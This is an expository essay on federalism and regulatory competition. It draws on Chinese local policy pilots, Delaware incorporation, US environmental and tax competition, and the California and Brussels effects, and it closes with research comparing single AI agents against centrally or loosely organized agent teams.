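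Design can also affect how power is centralized, even if the final distribution is the same. Switzerland centralized mainly through constitutional amendments, which its voters had to approve. In the United States, much of the centralization came through court rulings, federal laws that left the states to fill in details, and conditional grants. Swiss citizens therefore had an obvious opportunity to oppose a transfer of power, which Americans often lacked. The Swiss rule did not keep power in the cantons, but it made the transfers more open, and centralizing openly with voters' consent is less of a failure than centralizing by creep.

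### Growing spillovers

A federation may need to become somewhat more centralized over time. If trade, traffic and pollution cross borders more than they used to, the case for centralization under Oates's theorem is stronger than it was at the founding. Oates argued in 1972 that growing interdependency creates "a presumption in favor of centralizing tendencies".

In the earlier example of two states with different safety rules, full autonomy did far more harm once mismatches between the rules became more damaging. A federation that responded by giving its center more influence over the rules would score as more centralized on the seven-point scale. One that kept its original division of powers would look healthier on that scale, even though its residents would become much worse off.

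Some of the record fits this explanation. Environmental protection was among the fields that centralized most, while schools and law enforcement were still the most decentralized in 2010. The arrival of motor vehicles led to more central control of road transport in Australia and the United States.

Cars did not lead to centralization in Canada, however. New media did in Switzerland, while the German states kept control by coordinating with one another. Spillovers create a need for coordination, and transferring power to the center is only one way to meet it. Outside Canada, lawmaking also became more centralized in almost every field, including some where spillovers are probably weak. This was partly because voters came to expect similar public services wherever they lived. Germans in particular strongly prefer uniform policies. Such preferences may be a good reason to centralize even where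 there are no spillovers.

The scores measure who decides, not how well, so they cannot show which transfers of power were justified. Judging that requires checking, in each policy field, whether cross-border effects had grown before the power moved and whether the units could have dealt with them together. It also helps to check whether the center kept the power after the original reason for the transfer disappeared. After some wars, central governments gave back much of the power they had taken during the fighting.

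## Records of local policy experiments in China

Records from China give some evidence of whether centralizing power improves policy. Chinese governments issue and enforce policy mainly through written documents, so researchers can trace a policy from the office that first wrote it to the places that copied it. China is a unitary state whose localities have no protected powers, but they still compete, largely for the approval of the central government, which controls their leaders' careers.

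### How the center runs the competition

China has 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures (mostly cities with the counties around them), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships below the central government. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes how the Communist Party's Organization Department oversees appointments and promotions at every level. The party often moves leaders from one locality to another, so their careers depend more on their superiors than on the residents of any one place.

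The center also organizes trials of new policies. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe the usual steps:

1. A central ministry publishes general guidelines for the trial.
2. It assigns some localities as "experimentation points" or invites volunteers. Often it picks provinces, which then pick prefectures or counties.
3. Each site publishes its own plan and tries the policy. The ministry may add sites in later waves.
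4. If the center considers the trial a success, it holds up some sites as models and makes the policy national. If not, the trial quietly stops expanding.

China began a trial of carbon trading in five large cities and two provinces in 2011 and extended the policy nationwide in 2021. The Communist Party has worked this way since the 1940s, when it carried out land reform region by region because it could not do so everywhere at once.

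The center adopts some localities' policies for the whole country, so policy pilots add something like a tournament to the yardstick competition between local leaders.

### Evidence for promotion contests

Blanchard and Shleifer hold that the party rewards local leaders for growth. The best-known evidence for this view is Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). They studied China's top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

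Later studies disagree about how much economic growth affects officials' promotion. *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2013) found that between 1993 and 2009, growth was more strongly correlated with promotion for provincial leaders who had once worked alongside top politicians. *Meritocracy or Patronage* (Su and Tao, 2024) found that such ties improved provincial officials' chances of promotion between 1978 and 2020, while economic performance did not. One level down, *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (Wiebe, 2021) found no correlation between growth and promotion among prefecture leaders. Luo and colleagues did find a correlation for prefecture leaders between 2004 and 2020, though it was much weaker in the later years.

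Su and Tao also dispute the mechanism. Official evaluations cover five aspects of a leader's performance, and growth is a small part of one of them. The final ratings rest on the opinions of peers, subordinates and superiors, and no rule links them to promotion. The evaluation system also took shape only in the second half of the 1990s, too late to explain the growth of the 1980s. Party leaders could have rewarded growth informally before then, so the timing is a stronger objection to a formal points system than to the idea of a contest. Su and Tao add that local officials can easily manipulate their statistics, so a correlation between growth and promotion may partly reflect a reward for reporting growth.

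In 2006, Cai and Treisman questioned the claim that decentralization caused China's economic success. They thought that pro-growth policies came out of rivalry between pro-market and conservative factions in Beijing. In *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (2024), Chen, Li and Zhu argue instead that farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials started many of the major reforms, including the land reform of the late 1970s, and that some of them defied explicit prohibitions from Beijing.

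Both accounts could be partly right, since Chen, Li and Zhu also describe a divided party leadership. A county might start a reform without permission, and the reform might then survive because a faction in Beijing protected it. Evidence that the county acted first would not show whether its initiative or the faction's protection mattered more.

### What the center learns from pilots

Career incentives have shaped China's policy pilots, whatever effect promotion contests had on growth. Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents issued between 1980 and 2020 and identified 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54% became national policy. These figures come from the 2021 working paper, and the main findings also hold in the published version, Wang and Yang (2025).

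China's National Development and Reform Commission says experimentation sites should be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang compared income per person at each experiment's sites with income elsewhere in the year before the trial. The sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of all experiments.

Experiments that involved only one ministry leaned toward rich places slightly more than those that involved several. The lean therefore doesn't seem to come from testing complicated policies where local government is most capable, which a ministry might have good reason to do. It was also stronger for policies that the center had not already scheduled for national adoption, where an unbiased trial would have been most useful.

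Career incentives explain much of the tilt toward richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to win promotion, while those in failed ones had no such advantage. Leaders with more to gain from promotion brought more experiments to their prefectures. Ministers also favored provinces where they had worked. After they took office, their ministries assigned those provinces 29% more experiments. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicting incentives within the hierarchy account for nearly half of the tilt.

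Local governments also made a special effort during trials. Each experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant part of its budget by about 5%, and by more if its leaders had strong career incentives. Other counties did not increase their spending in this way when the policy went national.

The choice of sites and the extra effort can mislead the center. Suppose a reform raises yearly growth by 2 percentage points in rich counties and lowers it by 1 point in poor ones. If 30% of counties are rich, adopting it everywhere changes average growth by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points. The ministry tries it in ten counties, eight of them rich, and local leaders spend extra money that adds 0.6 points to growth in each. Measured growth then rises by 2.6 points in the rich sites and falls by 0.4 points in the poor ones.

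| How the center reads the results | Estimated effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Takes the average of the ten sites | +2.0 |
| Subtracts the effect of the extra spending only | +1.4 |
| Corrects for the share of rich counties only | +0.5 |
| Makes both corrections | −0.1 |

If the center makes only one of the two corrections, it will still adopt a slightly harmful policy. A larger trial would not help, because a hundred counties with the same mix and the same extra spending would also average +2.0. Choosing sites at random would solve only part of the problem, because the center would still have to learn how much the extra spending had contributed, and the leaders who know that have a reason not to reveal it.

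To test whether the center makes such corrections, Wang and Yang looked at chance events during trials. Some counties earned more from land sales because of their terrain and changes in national interest rates, neither of which reflects the merits of the policy on trial. If a site's land revenue doubled for this reason, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The likelihood rose by 7.1 points if a site's leader was replaced during the trial by someone whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger. Both results indicate that the center did not fully discount local circumstances.

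Once policies went national, their measured effect on local growth was 74% smaller than in the trials. The places that gained the most were similar to the trial sites. Since those sites were mostly rich, such experiments may have widened regional inequality.

Later waves of an experiment can sometimes correct the bias from unrepresentative early sites. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties joined an experiment that let provinces manage county finances directly instead of through prefectures. The first sites were much richer than other counties, but later waves included poorer ones. Wang and Yang found that the change helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and they project that adopting it everywhere would have had no net effect. The central government ended the experiment in 2015 without making it national.

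Wang and Yang did not compare policies that went through trials with policies that skipped them, so their findings don't show that China would have done better without pilots. Their records also leave out local initiatives that never won formal central backing. If success in a trial did nothing for a leader's career, the results would be less distorted, but fewer leaders would volunteer.

### Where new policies start and how they spread

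Luo and colleagues looked beyond official pilots. They assembled 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports and picked out the names of policies that prefectures said they had carried out between 2004 and 2020. They then searched the whole collection for each name to find where it first appeared and who used it later. One such policy, the "river chief" system, makes a named official responsible for the condition of a waterway. It first appeared in Zhejiang province in 2003.

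Of 115,679 policies, 82% first appeared in a local document. About a third of these never spread beyond the place where they began, and about a quarter later became national policies or central experiments. The local share depends on what counts as a policy, and it fell to 64% when Luo and colleagues took the names from document titles instead of work reports. Some policies that look local may also have had a central sponsor, because the documents don't record whether Beijing privately encouraged a mayor beforehand.

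Because the party rotates officials, Luo and colleagues could compare the same leader in different places and different leaders in the same place. Differences between leaders explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between prefectures. When the leader who had introduced a policy left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 42% and did not recover within five years. The policy had not changed, so much of its earlier spread probably came from the leader promoting it to win credit. The number of places that adopt a policy is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

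Credit also gives leaders a reason not to copy each other's policies. Two prefecture leaders of similar age, education and experience are likely to compete for the same promotions, and adopting a rival's policy strengthens the rival's record. A one-standard-deviation increase in this similarity lowered the chance that one prefecture adopted the other's policy by 1.2%. The effect is small, but it discourages copying between the prefectures with the most to learn from one another, because the party tends to post similar leaders to economically similar prefectures.

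Luo and colleagues illustrate this with license plates. Shanghai auctions them to limit the number of cars and spends the proceeds on public transportation. Beijing chose a free lottery in 2011. Many observers suspected rivalry, but an official said the city wanted to protect the poor, and the anecdote is consistent with either explanation.

In Callander and Harstad's model, units experiment less because they can easily copy their neighbors. By contrast, China's promotion system rewards officials for experimenting, perhaps too much, and makes them reluctant to use what their rivals have learned.

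### The change after 2013

When Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012, he wanted to end a situation critics summed up as "government orders never leave Zhongnanhai" (the leadership's compound in Beijing). Luo and colleagues measured what followed with two indices, both of which are high for leaders who were early to adopt policies that later spread widely. The innovation index covers policies that started locally, and the compliance index covers those that started at the center.

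| | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefectures adopting a typical new central policy within three years | About 10 | Nearly 30 |
| Prefectures adopting a typical new local policy within three years | About 5 | About 5 |
| Share of a prefecture's policies that were top-down | About 30% | 42% |
| Promotion chances of a leader one standard deviation higher on innovation | 8.2% higher | No clear difference |
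| Promotion chances of a leader one standard deviation higher on compliance | No clear difference | 7.8% higher |

Local documents also came to resemble the central originals about twice as closely, which suggests that localities were adapting central policies less.

Local officials responded differently to central policies because the party had started rewarding compliance. Counting central orders would not have revealed this change, since it did not appear in the center's share of new policies or of all documents. The shift was faster and more deliberate than centralization creep.

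Other things changed in China's economy during those years, so the timing alone does not prove that Xi's new incentives were the cause. Luo and colleagues offer further evidence from the central "leading groups" that Xi set up for different policy fields at different times. In the six fields they examined, policymaking generally became more centralized after a group began work. Wang and Yang give another reason why the number of new experiments fell from a peak of 76 in 2013 to about half that in 2020. Some ministries took direct control of their local offices and then ran fewer experiments, as the M-form model predicts.

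### The measured cost of centralization

To estimate the downside of centralization, Luo and colleagues examined industrial policies, which have fairly clear goals. They used two measures of how well each policy's promoted industry suited the place. The first divides the industry's share of local investment over the previous ten years by its share of national investment. If carmakers received 6% of investment in a city and 3% nationwide, the city would score 2 for cars. The second is based on whether the industry's main suppliers were already strong there.

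Top-down policies matched local conditions 18% to 22% less well than policies without central involvement. The gap was about the same among policies that offered firms subsidies, so officials who repeated central slogans and did nothing do not fully explain it. Wind power, for example, first grew in the windy northwest. After the central government began to promote it in 2013, provinces with little wind, such as Hunan and Hubei, built wind farms that their owners later abandoned.

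Well-matched policies worked better. A one-standard-deviation improvement on the investment measure was associated with 29% more industrial output, 32% more exports and 19% more patent filings. For the supplier measure, the increases were 8%, 1% and 9%, respectively.

Centralization also had a benefit. Before 2013, a prefecture's policies suited it slightly less well if more of its economically similar neighbors had leaders who were rivals of its own. That penalty disappeared once local innovation no longer won promotions. Luo and colleagues set this gain against the loss:

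| Per year | Cost of poorer matches | Benefit of less rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 580 billion yuan | 121 billion yuan |
| Exports | 437 billion yuan | 91 billion yuan |
| Patent filings | 10,486 | 2,194 |

These amounts are much less certain than the gap in matching. The output cost is the product of four numbers: 2,562 policies that became top-down, a loss of 0.274 in the match score, a 31.9% effect on output per point of that score, and a base of 1.962 billion yuan. That product is about 440 billion yuan, not 580 billion. In a later summary, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) put the losses at 400 billion yuan of output, 32 billion of exports and only about 750 patents. The comparison also works only if the policy counts used for the cost and the benefit cover the same length of time, which is unclear from the 2025 paper.

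The estimate also omits most of what a central government might hope to gain, such as a secure supply of essential products or cleaner air in neighboring provinces. Luo and colleagues found that the central government was more likely than local ones to promote industries important to national security and polluting industries, where coordination could limit the harm to neighboring areas. Taking both into account reduces the gap in matching by 21% to 30%. They found no sign that the central government chose industries with larger world markets, faster long-run growth or greater savings from scale.

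The measure of matching also gives a score of zero to any attempt to build a new industry in a place with no earlier investment in it. But some harms of centralization leave no record. If a city official had a good idea after 2013 but didn't propose it because she thought it would do nothing for her career, there is no document to count.

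## Studies of regulatory competition in the United States and Europe

American states and European countries compete for companies, while Chinese local leaders compete mostly for their superiors' approval. Researchers have looked for races to the bottom in fields including company law, environmental enforcement and taxation.

### Delaware and American company law

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are. That state's law then governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders. If the board and shareholders agree, the company can later switch to another state's law without moving any employees, which makes leaving a jurisdiction unusually easy.

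Delaware has attracted by far the most companies. It produces about 0.4% of national output, but its share of listed companies rose from about 35% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2010 (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2026, *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*). Business fees brought the state $767 million in 2009, a quarter of its budget (Anderson and Manns, 2015, *The Delaware Delusion*).

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware earned this money by favoring managers over shareholders. Managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so a state that wants their business has reason to protect them from lawsuits and takeovers. Cary called for federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law. Such a company would struggle to raise money, and a buyer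 could take it over cheaply and replace the managers. In effect, they disagreed about whether shareholders can judge the quality of the law and act on it.

### Does Delaware law make companies more valuable?

Several researchers have measured how a company's share price moves when it announces that it will change its state of incorporation, usually to Delaware. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, reports that the price rises by around 1%. This result is consistent with Cary's view, because shareholders have to approve the move and would probably reject one that clearly hurt them. The figure also leaves out companies whose managers prefer to stay under the lax law of their current state.

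In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines compared companies by Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. He found that between 1981 and 1996, companies incorporated in Delaware were worth about 5% more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere.

That result has not held up well. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, point out that Daines's estimate jumped from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992, although Delaware's law can hardly have improved that much in a year. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, found an advantage only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, had no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

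Selection is a further problem. If moving to Delaware really added 5% to a company's value, companies that stayed away must have differed in some way that made them forgo the gain. Perhaps they had worse managers, which would also explain their lower value. Bebchuk and Cohen found that the company characteristics they could observe, many of which Daines had also used, explained only 13% of the choice between Delaware and other states.

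Anderson and Manns used mergers as another test of whether investors value Delaware law. When a Delaware company buys an Ohio company, for example, the Ohio company's assets come under Delaware law. If investors valued that law, such a merger should create more value than one in the opposite direction. In a sample of more than 600 acquisitions between 2001 and 2011, the gains were almost identical in both directions. Francis (2015), in *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?*, reports evidence suggesting that Delaware incorporation lowers a company's value. Nevada shields directors and officers from liability much more than Delaware does, but Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, found no convincing evidence that incorporating there hurts share prices. Rhee (2023) concludes that states never competed on the quality of their law.

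Delaware's law is probably neither much better nor much worse for shareholders than other states' laws. But comparing states cannot show how competition has affected all of them. Suppose competition for managers' favor had lowered the value of every American company by 10%, and Delaware's experienced judges had then raised the value of Delaware companies by 1%. Those companies would look slightly better than the rest even though competition had done a lot of harm.

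Bebchuk and colleagues found that states with many anti-takeover laws kept more of their own companies and drew more from elsewhere, while California, which had no such laws, did poorly. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania did not suffer in the competition for companies after passing extreme versions, although share prices there fell. Later work has weakened this evidence for Cary's view. Eldar and Magnolfi found that existing public companies were less likely to be incorporated in states with strong anti-takeover laws. Kahan found that these laws made no clear difference to newly listed companies once he accounted for the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its law.

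### How many states compete?

Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2001 and 2002 that only Delaware was making a serious effort to attract incorporations. Most other states charged a low flat tax, or taxed only business done in the state, so they had little to gain from them. None had built a specialized court to match Delaware's. Nevada became a partial exception when it raised its maximum tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003, and it has since attracted about 6–7% of companies that incorporate outside their home state.

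In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argues that Delaware's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which can take over an issue once it becomes important enough. If he is right, Delaware's law partly reflects what its officials think Congress will tolerate, and states compete within unwritten limits.

More states may now be joining the competition for incorporations. Texas opened a specialized business court in 2024. Tesla has moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, and TripAdvisor has moved its own to Nevada. Eldar and Magnolfi note that such moves are still limited, and that a founder or an unusually powerful chief executive controls most of the companies involved. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder, which looks like a response to the threat of companies leaving.

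Researchers also disagree about why Delaware pulled ahead. Eldar and Magnolfi attribute virtually all of its rise between 1980 and 2010 to takeovers and the growth of institutional investors such as pension funds, which made flexible law and expert judges more valuable. Sarath Sanga attributes most of the increase after a series of legal changes in 1985 and 1986 to network benefits, meaning that as more companies use Delaware law, more lawyers and investors know it and more court decisions clarify it. The periods they study overlap, so they give different causes for much of the same growth. If companies want familiar law, a state with better law may attract few of them, and competition may not improve the law.

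### Environmental enforcement

For much of American pollution law, the federal government sets minimum standards and the states enforce them. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007) reports that states carried out 96% of inspections under the Clean Water Act in 2003. A state that wants to attract factories cannot go below the federal minimum, but it can send out fewer inspectors. Almost half the senior state officials Konisky surveyed thought enforcement was an important factor when companies chose where to build.

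Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested whether states respond to each other in this way, using records of air, water and hazardous-waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000. The basic equation in such studies is

E = δR + controls

where E is a state's enforcement, such as inspections per regulated facility, and R is the average for the states it competes with. If δ is 0.5, a state makes one fewer inspection per hundred facilities when its rivals make two fewer. Because rivals also respond to the state, Konisky used only the part of R that he could predict from facts such as the rivals' income and population.

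A positive δ does not prove a race to the bottom, since states may be following one another upward. In a race to the bottom, a state relaxes its enforcement when its rivals are laxer but does not tighten it when they are stricter. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet looked for this pattern in what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution, and Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, looked for it in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. The three studies reached three different results:

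| Study | Do states follow laxer rivals? | Do they follow stricter rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Woods, surface mining | Yes | No |
| Fredriksson and Millimet, pollution-control spending | No | Yes |
| Konisky, air, water and waste enforcement | Yes | Yes |

Only Woods found the pattern that a race to the bottom would produce. The measures may explain some of the disagreement, since pollution-control spending depends on a state's industries as well as its rules. Shared shocks could also make states look as if they were copying each other, for example if a regional recession cut several states' inspection budgets at once. Konisky used a method meant to account for such shocks.

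A survey published in 2001 found that many state clean-air programs exceeded federal standards, and that they did so in response to citizens' demands rather than economic pressure. Other states have forbidden their environmental agencies to regulate more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) found that competition with neighbors and economic rivals helped these laws spread. States can therefore compete to weaken regulation even when there is a federal minimum, but the minimum limits how far they can go.

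Legal scholars disagree about whether the fear of such races justifies federal floors. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, considers the argument flawed as a general case for floors, but accepts that pollution crossing state lines is a sound reason for federal rules. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, expected competition between states to fail if Congress repealed the floors. A rule from Donald Trump's first term provided a limited test by narrowing federal protection of surface water. Public water systems that used surface water then had more health violations, particularly in states without protections of their own. The federal floor had evidently prevented some violations, though states may have left the gap open for reasons other than competition.

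### Tax competition

Tax rates are easier to compare than inspections, and early estimates suggested that countries respond strongly to each other's rates. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s. When other countries cut their corporate tax rates by an average of one percentage point, a country typically cut its own by about 0.7 points.

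Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson (2017) reached the opposite result for American states in *Tax Competition Among U.S. States*. They studied taxes on capital in 48 states from 1965 to 2006. After allowing for delayed responses and for shocks that hit every state, they found that states tended to move their rates in the opposite direction from their rivals. When they left out either correction, they got the usual result that states move their rates in the same direction as their rivals. They conclude that rates fell together mainly because states were reacting to the same events. A state that loses investment to a neighbor's tax cut may have to raise its own rate to keep paying for services.

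A 2000 reform in Finland made it possible to separate competition from shared shocks more cleanly. The government raised the minimum property-tax rates for municipalities, so those below the new minimum had to increase theirs. If municipalities compete, the neighbors of those municipalities should have raised rates too, even if they already met the new minimum. Teemu Lyytikäinen (2012), in *Tax Competition Among Local Governments*, found no significant response, although the usual statistical method suggested one for the same municipalities. Property is hard to move, so the result may not carry over to corporate taxes. But it casts doubt on studies in any field that infer competition only from neighbors changing their policies together.

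Even when governments do respond to their neighbors, they may not be trying to attract firms. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995), in *Incumbent Behavior*, found that American governors who could run again responded to tax changes in neighboring states, while those barred by term limits did not. This fits yardstick competition, because only governors who face re-election need to worry about voters comparing them with their neighbors. Governments may also copy a neighbor because its policy worked. One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at whom governments copy. A government competing for car factories would likely watch other places that could host one, while a government trying to learn would likely also copy successes in places it doesn't compete with.

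### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's rules on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to keep selling in California, and once they had designed cleaner cars for that market, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. German carmakers, which already sold cleaner cars in the United States, supported stricter European standards in the 1980s, while French and Italian rivals that made smaller cars resisted them.

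Whether a company adopts the strict standard everywhere depends on what it costs to make two versions. Suppose a carmaker sells 1 million cars a year in places with lax rules and 300,000 in a strict state. It earns $2,000 on each car before the cost of meeting the strict rule, which is $200 a car. It can build every car to the strict standard, make two versions, or leave the strict state. The table gives the yearly cost of each choice, in millions of dollars:

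| Extra fixed cost of a second version | Cars sold in the strict state | Strict version everywhere | Two versions | Leave the strict state | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 300,000 | 260 | 310 | 600 | Strict version everywhere |
| 150 | 300,000 | 260 | 210 | 600 | Two versions |
| 250 | 100,000 | 220 | 270 | 200 | Leave |

The strict rule spreads only in the first case. In the second, only the strict state gets cleaner cars. In the third, the carmaker leaves the strict state because the market there is too small.

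This also helps explain why car standards have tended to rise while the record on factory pollution is mixed. California can apply its exhaust rule to any new car sold there, wherever it was made, but its rules on factory smoke apply only to factories in the state, so a company can avoid them by building in Nevada.

In *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, Saikawa describes the wider evidence on whether globalization lowers environmental standards as mixed. She cites the argument that countries adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, when their main export markets have done so. If so, foreign buyers can raise standards without any government ordering it.

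California's influence also depends on the federal government. Federal law allows the state to set its own car standards only with a waiver. Other states may copy those standards but not write a third set, so carmakers face at most two. In June 2025, Congress and the president revoked the waivers for several of California's newest car and truck rules, and California sued.

### The Brussels effect

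Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a similar effect in 2012 and expanded on it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often apply European Union rules worldwide even though the EU has no power to make them do so. She gives five conditions for one government's rules to spread in this way:

1. Its market is large enough that companies will not give it up.
2. Its officials can write and enforce detailed rules.
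3. It chooses to make those rules strict.
4. The rules cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
5. Companies find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different markets.

The fifth condition often fails. Shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish company's terms to its American company's terms, so the law did not cover them. It could treat the two groups of users differently without building a second website. A company can also pay European wages in Europe and lower wages elsewhere, so a high minimum wage does not spread to other countries the way a limit on chemicals in a product does.

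The phrase "race to the top" can be misleading. Rules spread because a large market has adopted them and companies want to sell a single version of their product, so a bad rule can spread too. People in other countries may then pay for protection they did not want and had no vote on.

### Mutual recognition in Europe

The EU has another way to deal with different national rules, which leaves them in place. Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, contains 15–20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%, so the authorities told an importer that it could not sell Cassis in Germany. In 1979 the European Court of Justice sided with the importer. It held that a member state must normally admit goods that can be lawfully sold in another member state, unless it needs to keep them out for a reason such as public health or consumer protection. The court found that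 a label giving the alcohol content would protect German drinkers well enough.

In the earlier example of two states with different safety rules, mutual recognition would let a producer follow only one state's rules, which would reduce the cost of the mismatch without making the rules more alike. It also lets customers choose between products made under different rules. After the court applied the principle to beer in 1987, Germany could no longer block foreign beers that broke its purity law, but it could still require its own brewers to follow it. Many of them now use the law as a selling point.

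Customers can choose well only if they can judge what they are buying. They can read the strength of a liqueur on the bottle, but they cannot easily tell whether the paint on a toy is poisonous. Since the mid-1980s, the EU has therefore set essential safety requirements in common laws for toys, machinery and many other products. Manufacturers have some freedom in how to meet these requirements, and member states must admit products that comply.

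Banking shows what can happen when quality is hard to see and supervisors are responsible for risks that fall largely on foreigners. European rules that also covered Iceland let the Icelandic bank Landsbanki take deposits in Britain and the Netherlands under Icelandic supervision. It offered attractive interest rates, and hundreds of thousands of people opened accounts. When it failed in 2008, the British and Dutch governments compensated the depositors and then spent years recovering the money.

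Mutual recognition has also led to some Delaware-style competition for incorporations in Europe. In the Centros case of 1999, a Danish couple had formed a company in Britain, which required almost no starting capital, to do business in Denmark. The court ruled that Denmark had to register the company's branch, despite Denmark's own substantial capital requirement. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner (2008), in *Where Do Firms Incorporate?*, found that many more entrepreneurs from other EU countries then set up companies in Britain, mainly because of its low capital requirements and setup costs. In 2008 Germany introduced a type of company without its usual €25,000 minimum, but required the company to retain a quarter of its yearly profit. This new safeguard for creditors kept the change from being a full race to the bottom.

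### What predicts the direction

Four features help predict which way competition will push standards:

| | Standards are more likely to fall if | Standards are more likely to hold or rise if |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | It falls on outsiders, or on people who cannot respond | It falls on voters, customers or investors who can |
| Mobility | A firm can escape the rule by moving | The rule covers everything sold in a large market |
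| Visible quality | Buyers cannot judge the product | Buyers can see the difference or read it on a label |
| Floor | There is none, or competing units enforce it weakly | Someone outside the competition enforces it |

The evidence is weakest for the effect of mobility. Konisky found that states with more mobile industries did not respond more to their rivals' environmental enforcement, and neither did states with slower growth or more polluting industries. Only the size of a state's economy seemed to matter, with modest evidence that states with smaller economies responded more. Companies can easily change their state of incorporation, yet researchers have not found a clear loss to shareholders from Delaware's success in attracting them. Shareholders vote on such moves and can sell their shares, whereas people who live downstream from a factory may have neither option.

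## Controlled experiments on how teams of AI agents are organized

Researchers can directly vary how a team of AI agents is organized, whereas Konisky could only observe American states and could not choose which had strict or lax neighbors. From these experiments, researchers have learned a good deal about when a central coordinator helps a team, but less about competition, which they have mostly tested separately.

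### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organizing the same work:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent workers each attempt the task in isolation, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return.
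- In a decentralized team, three agents debate with one another and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange messages directly.

The latest version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each combining one of these architectures with one of nine models and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The most capable models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every architecture had the same tools and a similar total computing budget, so a team could not score higher just by using more computation. The table shows how much the success rate changed when a team replaced the single agent.

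| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent workers | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

With an orchestrator, success on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, the largest gain in the study. With independent workers, success in Minecraft fell from 57% to 17%, the largest loss. Decentralized teams did best on web research (a relative gain of 9.2%) and office tasks (5.6%). The average relative change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

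The financial tasks split easily. One worker can read company filings while another follows news about regulation, much as the self-contained regions of an M-form organization can work without waiting for each other. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed doing, and the other two jobs used up part of a fixed budget.

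More channels of communication also created more misunderstandings. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, centralized teams did slightly better, by two to five percentage points, with the strong model as worker than as orchestrator. This held for all three companies' models.

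### The 45% threshold

Teams helped less when a single agent already did well. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, additional agents tend to make results worse.

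The exact threshold is fragile because a slight change in the 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, would move it. The 0.236 is only suggestive after a correction for testing many factors at once. Kim and colleagues call this loss of benefit their most robust finding, but the estimate that passes both of their checks is a different one. It shows, unsurprisingly, that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well.

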